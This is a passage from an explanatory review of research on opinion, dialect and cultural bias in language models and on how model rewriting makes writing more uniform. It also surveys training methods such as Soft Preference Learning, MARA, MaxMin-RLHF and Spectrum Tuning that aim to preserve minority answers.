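A user who doesn't think to ask for an alternative gets the default answer, so it matters whose opinions and style that default resembles. It also matters how a model changes users' own writing, because someone who asks only for clearer wording may also get the model's style.

### The opinions that human feedback favoured

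Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and another developer, AI21 Labs. The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

score = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

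The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

The table compares the base model davinci with the feedback-trained text-davinci-003:

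| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But text-davinci-003 resembled every group less than davinci did, even liberals. It usually gave one option more than 99% of the probability, and no group is that unanimous. On contentious topics, the answer it favored tended to be the most common one among liberals and moderates. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. On religion, it was closer to conservatives.

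A model can score well without representing anybody's views. The smallest base model, ada, had the highest score for every ideological and income group, but it was the only model that didn't generally move closer to a group when told to answer as a member of it. It may have scored well just by spreading its probability over the options. Concentration on one answer isn't limited to these models. Jang and colleagues also found it when they used instruction-tuned models to simulate survey respondents.

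*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used open models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, which made it possible to compare them with their earlier versions. On 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries, the Llama 2 base model was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans than to Nigerians. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to the Chinese. Americans gained no significant advantage over Germans or Australians.

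### Dialects

Ryan and colleagues also tested how well models understand different kinds of English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. The model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

Base models got only 5–8% right, with a gap of about one percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Post-training improved accuracy for all three groups, but not equally. After SFT, one Mistral model's accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The largest gap in any model was 17.1 points. Preference training added little. The base models may already have understood American English better, however, since their accuracy was too low for much of a gap to show.

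Later research looked at reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream white American English. They also frequently gave the African American English texts lower scores. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a less consistent pattern. Eight reward models each preferred one dialect on average, but every model's preference reversed on some types of task. One reward model built on a Llama base model favoured standard American English, while its counterpart built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English.

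Language models themselves seem to lean towards the majority's style more consistently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models text in African American English and compared the probabilities of continuations in that dialect and in standard English. All six models preferred the standard continuation, and grammar triggered the preference more strongly than any other feature of the dialect. The models had this preference even though a person who writes in a dialect has already shown the model which style they use.

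### Cultures

Researchers often compare models' values with those of different countries by giving models questions from international surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which five GPT models all gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries, but the answers still leaned Western.

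*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated this kind of test with more models. All ten that gave usable results fell in the half of the cultural map that stresses self-expression over survival, as Western countries tend to. But the paper attributes this result more to the survey method, which consists of ten questions in English, than to the training text. If Western training text had caused the lean, a model adapted to Arabic should have moved towards Arab values, and it didn't.

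Another experiment partly avoids this problem by asking models for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries and written in seven languages, and compared the advice with survey results from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the population, with gaps of 0.82 in India and 1.85 in Nigeria. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which the paper attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japanese culture.

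The models' advice changed considerably when they were told the user's country, so they weren't giving everyone American advice. Following the user's stated background can replace one majority pattern with another, here a common belief about what Japanese people want. The lean was strongest on marriage and gender roles and reversed on authority at work.

### Training text, raters and developers

A view or style can become the default because it is common in the training text, because raters prefer it, or because developers choose it. These causes are easy to confuse, since the same groups may be prominent among the people who wrote the text, the raters, and the developers.

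*The One-Word Census*, which asked 105 models questions such as "Name a tree", found that the models' favourite answer was usually not the most common word in ordinary writing. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables and "potato" only four of 828 answers. Among the answers the models gave, the favourite was also the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. The favourite's average share was 63%, compared with the 12% it would have had if the models had chosen answers in proportion to word frequency.

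Word frequency is a crude guide, because people write about potatoes for many reasons besides naming a vegetable. It is better to compare the models' answers with those of people asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. In the open models with published intermediate versions, SFT moved answers towards the ones all the models share more than any other training stage did. Training text therefore seems to supply the likely candidates, while post-training does much to make one of them dominant.

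Some circumstantial evidence suggests that raters influence whose views a model reflects. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models resembled most were similar to the raters described in an OpenAI paper, many of whom were young and had college degrees. Hardly any of those raters were over 65, a group that every model represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution, however, that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models are unknown. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the same groups as the base models, so feedback doesn't always move models towards the views of liberals and the well-off.

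Ryan and colleagues tested the path from reward model to language model more directly. They had the Starling reward model score every country as an answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking correlated strongly (0.93) with Americans' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with this reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that opinions about countries rarely came up during preference training, so the bias had little chance to take effect. The preferences behind Starling also came from GPT-4, so any American opinions in them had already passed through another model.

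Developers influence these outcomes through their choice of examples and raters, sometimes without meaning to. Tülu's developers intended to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of their SFT examples were in other languages. The model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. Zephyr, which was trained on examples that were 99.9% English, got significantly worse at another question-answering task in six of the nine.

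Other defaults are deliberate, such as OpenAI's published rules on how its assistants should handle contested topics. These rules may not apply equally to every kind of question. Developers encourage models to avoid taking sides, but the feedback-trained models in Santurkar and colleagues' experiment declined to answer as few as 1–2% of the questions when declining was an option. Without access to a company's instructions and training data, outsiders usually can't tell whether a default was intended.

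### When every request is obeyed

If a thousand people each ask a model to improve a draft, but none asks it to keep what is distinctive about their writing, the model can do what they ask and still make their drafts more alike.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before the release of ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The requests were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared how widely the scores varied before and after the rewriting.

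They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21–50%. Variance is an average of squared distances, so the typical distance from the average fell by less, about 11–29%. The reduction was statistically significant in ten of the main table's twelve combinations of model, request and type of text. Gemini's rephrasing of Reddit stories reduced the variance by 16%, which could have been chance. When Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

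Texts can become more alike without a drastic change to any one of them. If every draft moves 10% of the way towards the same style, the differences between drafts shrink by 10% and the variance by 19%. Unrelated changes to each draft would tend to increase the variance.

Rewriting mostly preserved the content, since the original and rewritten versions had an embedding similarity above 0.95 in 87% of comparisons. A score that high shows that the two texts are about the same thing, but a rewrite could still reach it after dropping a qualification or spoiling a joke.

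### What a writer's style gives away

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original writing, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the score for predicting political party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The score for predicting age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for random guessing.

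After rewriting, the classifiers also more often mistook authors for people who were older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. Sourati and colleagues interpret this as a sign that rewriting amplifies the patterns of dominant groups and suppresses others. The shift towards Democrats was especially large, and many of the misclassified authors were Republicans. But the party and gender results come from only 710 texts, all from one collection about Congress. Human readers might also judge the authors differently, because the classifiers were trained on unedited writing and may have reacted to polish that a person would ignore.

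In the original texts, women used more social words and more negative emotion words than men. Rewriting preserved most of the difference in social words but nearly erased the difference in negative emotion words. Losing such differences matters to psychologists who study personality or mental health through people's word choices. It could also protect writers, because an employer or a government would find it harder to infer their traits.

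### Writing since ChatGPT

Besides these rewriting experiments, the study tracked writing on three websites over time, starting in January 2018. This analysis covered about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 research abstracts, which make up most of the study's 880,000 texts.

Writing complexity became less varied on all three sites after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In research abstracts, this variation had already been falling, and it began to fall nearly three times as fast. In the Reddit stories, it had shown no clear trend before the release. In local news, it dropped suddenly at the time of the release and then declined slightly further.

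The researchers also estimated how much of each month's writing came from AI and tested whether these estimates helped predict later changes in variety. The estimates helped for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, and the data covered only about two years after ChatGPT's release.

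Trends like these can't isolate the cause, because everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time and there is no similar group without it for comparison. Changes in who posted, what they wrote about or how moderators behaved could have contributed. The detector identifies AI text by how predictable it is, so it might also flag more texts if writing became more uniform for some other reason. The rewriting experiments make it plausible that language models caused part of the decline, but they don't show how much.

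### Better stories that are more alike

Writers who use a model for ideas keep more control than those who ask it to rewrite their work, since they can ignore its suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Of those with access to GPT-4, 88% used it at least once.

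Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness covered how suitable a story was for its readers and how likely it was to become a book. Access to one idea raised the scores by 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

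The assisted stories were also more alike. The researchers scored how similar each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unassisted stories. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the idea they were given.

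Stories could be rated more novel even as they became more alike, because each rater read only six of them and an idea that many writers had borrowed could still seem fresh. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

One experiment with very short stories can't show how general this is. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted output would be more typical than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

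The effect was stronger when people needed ideas on a narrow topic than when they could choose almost any idea, and it may continue after they stop using AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. People influenced each other's ideas long before AI, but a popular model can suggest the same example to millions of people.

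Sourati (2025) argues in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that people converge partly because they rely on the same models. If so, using models from different companies might restore some variety, provided those models give different answers.

### Switching to another company's model

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar language models' answers are, both within one model and between models. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and compared the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. When asked to describe iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone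 with our".

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so the least similar pairs of models were no closer than that. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model's answers were distinct from the others', and they would come from about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable. The models therefore overlap to some extent, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

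Labelling the ideas in the answers avoids these problems. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors about time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in answers from 43 of the original paper's models. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, so there was no real second group, and the models agreed even more than the original description implied. In new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rivers appeared in 80.5%. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor.

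*The One-Word Census* provides stronger evidence because it counts exact matches and compares some of them with people's answers. Across models from more than 20 developers, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% for tools. Answers were slightly more concentrated when only major developers were included. The less common answers were also alike, with mustard making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

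A user can find more variety by looking beyond the main assistants. Microsoft's open model Phi-4 was the most unusual, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. In a sample of 22 of these answers, 15 were valid and most of the other seven were in the wrong category. Models from smaller developers and models trained to play characters also tended to be less typical. Successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist, while Claude became less conformist from its fifth generation on.

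Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why models from different companies agree. They suggest that the companies may use similar data or train on text from each other's models. Reward models could also contribute to the agreement. In a separate part of the study, 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. If different companies' reward models give the same one of these answers the highest score, training would push their assistants towards it.

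## Training methods meant to keep minority answers

If neither a careful prompt nor another company's model reliably gives users a different answer, developers can change the training. Researchers have tried changing nearly every part of it, including the KL penalty, the reward, how raters' choices are combined, and the training examples. They also disagree about the goal. Some methods aim to match the split among raters, some to give every good answer an equal share, and others only to make answers differ.

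### Changing the penalty

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, uses the same rewards and data as ordinary preference optimisation. It gives separate weights to the KL penalty's two terms, entropy (for variety) and cross-entropy (for closeness to the reference model):

average reward + w × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Setting w equal to β gives back the usual objective. With two answers, and a share p of raters preferring A, the optimum is

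P(A) ∝ ref(A)^(β/w) × p^(1/w)

The raters' share now has the exponent 1/w, so developers can reduce amplification without tying the model more closely to the reference model. The table shows the result for an 80/20 split among raters, with β fixed at 0.1:

| Entropy weight w | Share of A, even reference model | Share of A, reference model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
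| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |

At w = 1, the model's answers match the split among raters if the reference model gives each answer equal probability, and come close to it otherwise. When w is above 1, the model gives the minority's answer more often than the share of raters who prefer it.

A high entropy weight also weakens the reference model's protection against bad text. Suppose the reference model gives a fluent sentence ten billion times the probability of a garbled one. At w = 1 and β = 0.1, that ratio shrinks to ten to one, and any further preference for the fluent sentence must come from the reward.

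Slocum and colleagues used Soft Preference Learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on public preference data, and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared this model with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety for all nine pairs of measures, and for six of the nine when the DPO model also used methods that cut off improbable tokens.

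Soft Preference Learning has an advantage over raising the temperature because its optimum is the original one with a temperature of w/β applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. In a test with two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning gained similar variety with much less damage to the text.

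Quality still fell as w rose, and the best results came from settings between w = β and w = 1, so the setting that represents raters proportionally did not work best. These experiments measured variety, quality and accuracy, but most did not measure whether the model's answers matched the raters' split.

Xiao and colleagues work out which penalty would reproduce that split. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the objective must reward entropy with a weight of exactly 1 and must not include the reference model. The optimal probability of an answer is then proportional to exp(reward), which gives 80% and 20% in the example regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

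Without a reference model, the method failed to produce natural text. The small OPT-1.3B model ended up with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. There are far more meaningless strings of tokens than meaningful ones, and each keeps some probability. A sensible answer that scores 10 points higher than a nonsensical one is about 22,000 times as probable, but if there are a million nonsensical answers for each sensible one, the nonsensical answers still have 98% of the total probability.

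Their solution applies the matching rule only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and uses the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. The reference model is therefore a filter again, and an unusual answer below the threshold gets no protection, however many raters like it.

To test this version, Xiao and colleagues took pairs of generated answers and measured the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are improvements, but a model that always gave an answer preferred by only 21% of raters would also score 1.57. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and its answers grew from 108 tokens to 254. The reported entropy of its answers fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. The entropy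 figures appear to be averages per token, so the longer answers may still have been more varied as a whole.

For mathematics and code, Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep the penalty but replace the usual KL divergence with alternatives such as forward KL. Training then includes practice on the starting model's own answers. Li et al. report higher accuracy on one attempt and over several, and less forgetting of other skills. But forward KL doesn't make a rare correct solution any more common relative to a familiar one.

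### Changing the reward

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, does change that ratio. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and among the answers that pass it, training picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Each good answer y gets a new one:

new reward of y = reward of anchor + β × ln(reference probability of anchor / reference probability of y)

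MARA's bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference among good answers, so the optimal model gives them all the same probability. For example, if the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, MARA at β = 0.1 adds 0.1 × ln 99, or 0.46, to the rarer solution's reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules. The method changes only a couple of lines in an existing algorithm. But it works only on the answers sampled in each training batch, so a good answer that the model never writes gets no bonus.

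On disputed questions, MARA's effect depends on the threshold. An answer that 20% of raters prefer scores 1.39 below its rival, so a threshold near the top score excludes it and MARA does not raise its probability. A threshold low enough to include the answer raises its probability to 50%. MARA also equalises probability across texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand good wordings ends up with far more probability than an idea with ten.

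*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to shares of 80% and 20%. This prevents collapse without relying on the KL penalty, which can then be used only to keep the model near its starting point. The method works when rewards have a natural zero, such as the number of tests passed. Reward model scores don't have a natural zero, because only the differences between them matter.

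### Setting the shares directly

In the methods so far, the shares follow from the rewards. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose them. Their objective adds a second penalty, for the distance between the views the model expresses and a target distribution:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference) − κ × KL(views expressed ‖ target)

They prove that this changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the model still favours the same answers as under ordinary RLHF, so arguments for an unpopular position should be as well written as reward training can make them. The share of a view is a compromise between the RLHF result and the target:

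optimal share ∝ (share under RLHF)^(β/(β + κ)) × (target share)^(κ/(β + κ))

In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1 and a target of 80/20, the majority's view gets 99.95% at κ = 0.1, 93% at κ = 1 and 82% at κ = 10. The second penalty has to be many times stronger than the usual one to bring the model near its target. But even a moderate penalty keeps the minority's view from vanishing, since at κ = 1 its share stays at about 6% or more however small β becomes.

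Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, needs two language models as judges. One checks whether a prompt touches on the disputed value, and the other rates each answer on a scale between the two sides. Training pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares them with the target, because estimating the shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples.

If proportions are measured across all prompts together, a model could meet a 50/50 target by always favouring planning in questions about travel and always favouring spontaneity in questions about dinner parties. Two people who asked the same question would then get answers favouring the same side. Dierking and colleagues still argue that proportions across prompts are the more natural goal, since few users repeat a request to see whether the answer changes.

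The evidence is preliminary. In two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, researchers rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for another value. Training moved the first value towards the rewarded side and the second closer to its target. The researchers haven't yet established whether the method also preserves steerability, or how well it works when the reward and the target both affect the same question.

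### Giving groups or people their own reward

All these objectives begin with one reward model, which may already have averaged away a minority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that satisfied both groups of simulated film-review readers, avoids this by learning several reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat until the groups stop changing. At every step of language-model training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model to raise that group's reward.

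They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model with three pairs of simulated user groups, and the procedure sorted every user correctly within four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the starting model's. Each cell gives the win rate for group A, then for group B:

| Pair of groups | One reward, equal groups | One reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
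|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF brought group B above 50% in every pair without harming group A. However, it seems to have learned its groups from equal numbers of users, so the column with equal groups is the closer comparison. In that column, group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points, and the two smaller gains mean little with only 50 prompts.

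The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but the data doesn't put them on a common scale. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction about that group unchanged, but it can stop the group from counting as the worst served. Developers must therefore choose the scale themselves, which amounts to deciding how much each group's dissatisfaction counts.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, takes the division further and argues for learning what each individual wants. A system could store a short numerical profile of each user, train a small add-on to the model for each one, or place a record of the user's past preferences in the prompt. It could also split the reward into a shared part and a personal part. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than models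 without personalisation.

This approach comes closest of these to following the user, and it can serve a minority without giving the majority worse answers. It doesn't help new users the system has no information about. It may also narrow what each person sees, since someone who always gets answers suited to their own taste will rarely see answers suited to other people's. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, locking in a person's current values, and psychological manipulation, and proposes common safety limits that personal preferences can't override.

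### Training on many answers

Supervised fine-tuning can reproduce a population's disagreement if the examples contain it, and *Spectrum Tuning* bases a training method on this. The researchers turned more than 40 data sources into over 90 tasks, including individuals' survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence is a description of the task followed by many outputs in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss.

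When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones, such as a person's previous survey answers. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the sequences and trained base models from three families for one pass through the data.

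They then asked for 100 answers to each of 22 new tasks where a program could check validity, such as naming members of a category. The table shows the average number of distinct valid answers:

| What the prompt contained | Base model | Ordinary assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

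The base models could produce many valid answers, but only when given examples. After Spectrum Tuning, models produced most of that variety from a plain description. They also matched target distributions, mostly of human answers, better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The ordinary assistants matched these distributions less well than their base models on every data set.

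Much of this comes from the choice of data. A version trained only on the first output in each sequence, much like ordinary SFT, matched distributions about as well (a divergence of 0.067, against 0.069) and gave 37.9 distinct valid answers from a description. It did worse when the prompt contained examples. The model gave only 12.7 distinct valid answers when trained on tasks with one correct answer, compared with 21.8 when trained on the same amount of the varied data.

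However, the tuned models were only about as capable as their base models on general tests, and generally less capable than ordinary assistants. On one set of open-ended chat requests, they gave more distinct usable answers than either base models or ordinary assistants. On another, they did no better than base models given examples, partly because they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". The paper raises the possibility that giving the best single answer and covering the whole range of answers conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models.

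*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a training method meant to let users switch variety on or off in a single model. It adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt, which a user who wants only one answer can leave out. During training, the model answers each request in six numbered roles, and each answer receives a reward for quality. An answer that passes a quality threshold, set from five answers by the starting model, receives a further reward for how much it differs from the most similar of the other roles' answers.

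For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the strongest rival method. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, up from 18. Its average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without roles, rose from 63% to 73%. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Numbered roles alone gave much less variety, and rewarding difference without a quality threshold ruined the answers given in roles.

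On a task of proposing future scientific papers, variety barely increased, from 0.16 to 0.18. A version that reasons before answering reached a distance of 0.91 between answers to the open-ended requests. Other researchers measured a similar distance between answers to unrelated questions, though the two scales may differ. The reasoning version's score on NoveltyBench, which measures both variety and quality, fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

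Another limit is that MoDA rewards an answer for being unlike the others, whether or not anyone holds the view it expresses, so it suits brainstorming better than representing people. In one example from the paper, when asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles gave six different books. Four have "night" in the title, and one is a crime novel that hardly fits the description.

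### In proportion or with extra weight

These methods would treat the same minority very differently. Suppose two groups of raters are each unanimous, 80% want answer A and 20% want answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often:

| Method | Share of answer B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.0001% |
| Soft Preference Learning, w = 1 | 20% |
| Preference matching | 20% |
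| MARA, only A above the threshold | 0.0001% |
| MARA, both above the threshold | 50% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, rewards on the same scale | 50% |
| Stance-distribution matching | close to whatever the developer sets, if κ is large |

MaxMin-RLHF would give B half of the answers even if only 2% of people wanted it. That may be right for a group with a lot at stake, but it could also let a small organised group gain a large share of the answers by rating consistently.

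Giving minority answers satisfies fewer users overall when users don't state their views and each wants an answer that agrees with their own. If 80% of users want answer A and 20% want answer B, always giving A satisfies 80% of them. Giving A and B in proportion satisfies 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and giving them equally often satisfies 50%. Users in the majority get their answer less often, while those in the minority go from never getting theirs to getting it a fifth or half of the time. A model that learns which answer each user wants can in principle satisfy everyone, which is the best argument for steerability and personal rewards over random variety. The calculation changes if people also benefit from meeting views they don't hold.

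Proportional methods also need a population to match. Soft Preference Learning and preference matching use the raters' preferences, so if most raters are young graduates in one country, a perfect match reproduces those graduates' opinions. Spectrum Tuning can match whichever group the prompt describes, provided the training data covers similar groups. A developer using stance-distribution matching could take the target from a national survey, but would have to decide which nation's survey applies to a user in Malaysia who writes in English. Gârbacea draws a broader point from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, as Gârbacea admits, but any way of combining conflicting preferences still favours some people over others.

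### Minority view or mistake

If everyone prefers A but a fifth of raters click the wrong button, the data show the same 80/20 split as if a fifth preferred B. A model trained to match that split then gives B 20% of the time, even though nobody prefers it. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of their raters' disagreement to random error, and suggest this as one reason performance dropped at high entropy weights. Gârbacea, by contrast, cites studies in which disagreement reflected real differences between people. The cause can differ between data sets, so developers have to check their own.

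Asking the same people again helps separate convictions from random errors, because convictions mostly stay the same from one occasion to the next. Developers can also test whether a rater's choices on some questions predict their choices on others. MaxMin-RLHF groups raters by such patterns, and careless raters should fit no group well. But it still puts everyone into a group, so a cluster of careless raters could become the worst-served group and steer the training.

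Neither check separates a legitimate view from a shared misconception, since people can be consistently wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which questions allow several answers. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only where no single answer is correct. Dierking and colleagues leave the decision to a judge model, and in MoDA, whoever adds the role decides. If a judge model misclassified a factual question as a dispute about values, training would push the model to give a false answer in a fixed share of cases. If it classified a question with several defensible answers as having only one, the model would lose a defensible answer, such as one of the two dates for Malaysia's independence.

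OpenAI's published rules focus on the individual user, who can override a default. On that view, a one-sided default is acceptable as long as the model remains steerable, so retraining a model to recognise opposing views would serve the stated aim more directly than matching it to a survey. Dierking and colleagues similarly argue that, with a perfectly steerable model, following written rules in general would only require working out which rule applies. The developer would still have to choose what the model says to a user who has expressed no preference.
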